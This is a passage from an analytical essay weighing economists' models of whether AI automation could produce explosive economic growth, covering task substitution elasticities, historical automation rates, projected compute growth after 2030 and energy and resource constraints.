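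Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, and consider values below about 0.33 implausible. That range doesn't measure how easily one task replaces another, and the elasticity between tasks could be lower. As Jones and Tonetti point out, firms automate more tasks when machines become cheaper relative to workers, which can make capital and labour look like closer substitutes than the tasks themselves are.

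Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the pace of automation is uncertain too. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic". The results imply that American private business has automated about 1.7% of its remaining human tasks each year since 1950, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry since 1987.

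With an elasticity of 0.3 and unlimited AI labour, 30% growth would require AI to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate. Going from 20% to 80% automation in seven or eight years would be fast enough. Explosive growth is therefore possible even with the economists' bottlenecks if the gap is narrow or effective compute grows quickly, but by using historical rates of automation, the economists assume that neither will make a large difference.

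Some readers disagree with Jones and Tonetti mainly on this point. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in their fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% on the view that automation will come earlier than they assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

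Economists also disagree about whether more compute will eventually let AI do hard tasks. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI will be confined to easy tasks for the foreseeable future, while Anton Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous range that AI will gradually climb. If Korinek is right, a finite increase in compute would close the gap between partial and full automation, whereas Acemoglu's assumption implies that training runs can grow for many years without automating much more of the economy.

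*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes these possibilities for physical work. People can keep some jobs while compute is limited because automating them costs too much. If compute grows without limit, human labour remains necessary only if some essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of compute. Robotics could therefore slow growth for decades even if all physical work can eventually be automated.

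### Whether compute growth could slow after 2030

Budgets and chip supplies can't keep growing at recent rates for long. Davidson's rate of 0.4 OOMs a year already assumes that the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. He let spending on that run rise to about 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion. The table combines several possible slowdowns, starting from the observed rates.

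| Conditions after 2030 | OOMs a year | Years to cross 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, and algorithms improve threefold | 0.88 | 11 |
| Budgets stop growing, chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, and algorithms improve threefold | 0.61 | 16 |
| The same, but algorithms improve 1.5-fold | 0.31 | 33 |
| The same, but algorithms improve 1.26-fold, as Cotra assumed | 0.23 | 43 |

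Crossing the gap would take 30 years only if algorithmic progress slowed sharply in addition to budgets being limited. The two could happen together, because slower growth in compute may slow algorithmic progress, unless AI takes over much of the research.

AI might also cross part of the gap by 2030. If AI first had a noticeable effect on the economy in 2026 and effective compute grew 12-fold a year for the next four years, that growth would cover 4.3 of the 10 OOMs. At the slowest rate in the table, the remaining 5.7 would take about 25 years, for a total of about 29. The crossing would therefore take more than 35 years only if the gap were wider than 10 OOMs, the slowdown came earlier, or growth after 2030 were even slower.

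The speed at which companies can build power stations, transmission lines and chip factories limits growth long before the physical supply of energy does. Erdil and Besiroglu put world energy use at about a thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth, and by their figure a one-gigawatt data centre would use only 1/40,000 of the world's present energy supply. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also list cooling and the limits to making chip components smaller as constraints. They expect investment to overcome some of these constraints, and their model assumes there is enough energy and supporting hardware.

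Resource limits and a slow transition could together prevent explosive growth, even if neither would alone. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy and land would allow output to grow at least 100-fold without efficiency gains. They say this would still permit explosive growth if the transition took 20 years or less. At an even rate, though, a 100-fold increase over 20 years is 26% a year, slightly below their threshold for explosive growth, and over 30 to 40 years it is only 12% to 17%. Explosive growth would then require much of the increase to happen within a few years, or resources to be used more efficiently.

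Full automation might also produce growth only close to the threshold. Growiec and Prettner expect that once machines can do all the work, output will grow about as fast as the world's stock of general-purpose computers and robots. They put the historical growth rate for computing at 20% to 30% a year. Training compute has grown much faster, but largely because developers concentrated more money and chips on individual training runs, which doesn't expand the rest of the economy at the same rate.

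Erdil and Besiroglu caution that the obstacles to explosive growth are probably correlated. If AI were less valuable than growth models predict, companies would invest less in it, automation would take longer, and governments would give up less by restricting it. If AI were very good at solving problems, it could help remove several bottlenecks at once. They estimate the overall chance of explosive growth this century at 33% to 66%, given AI that can do nearly all work.
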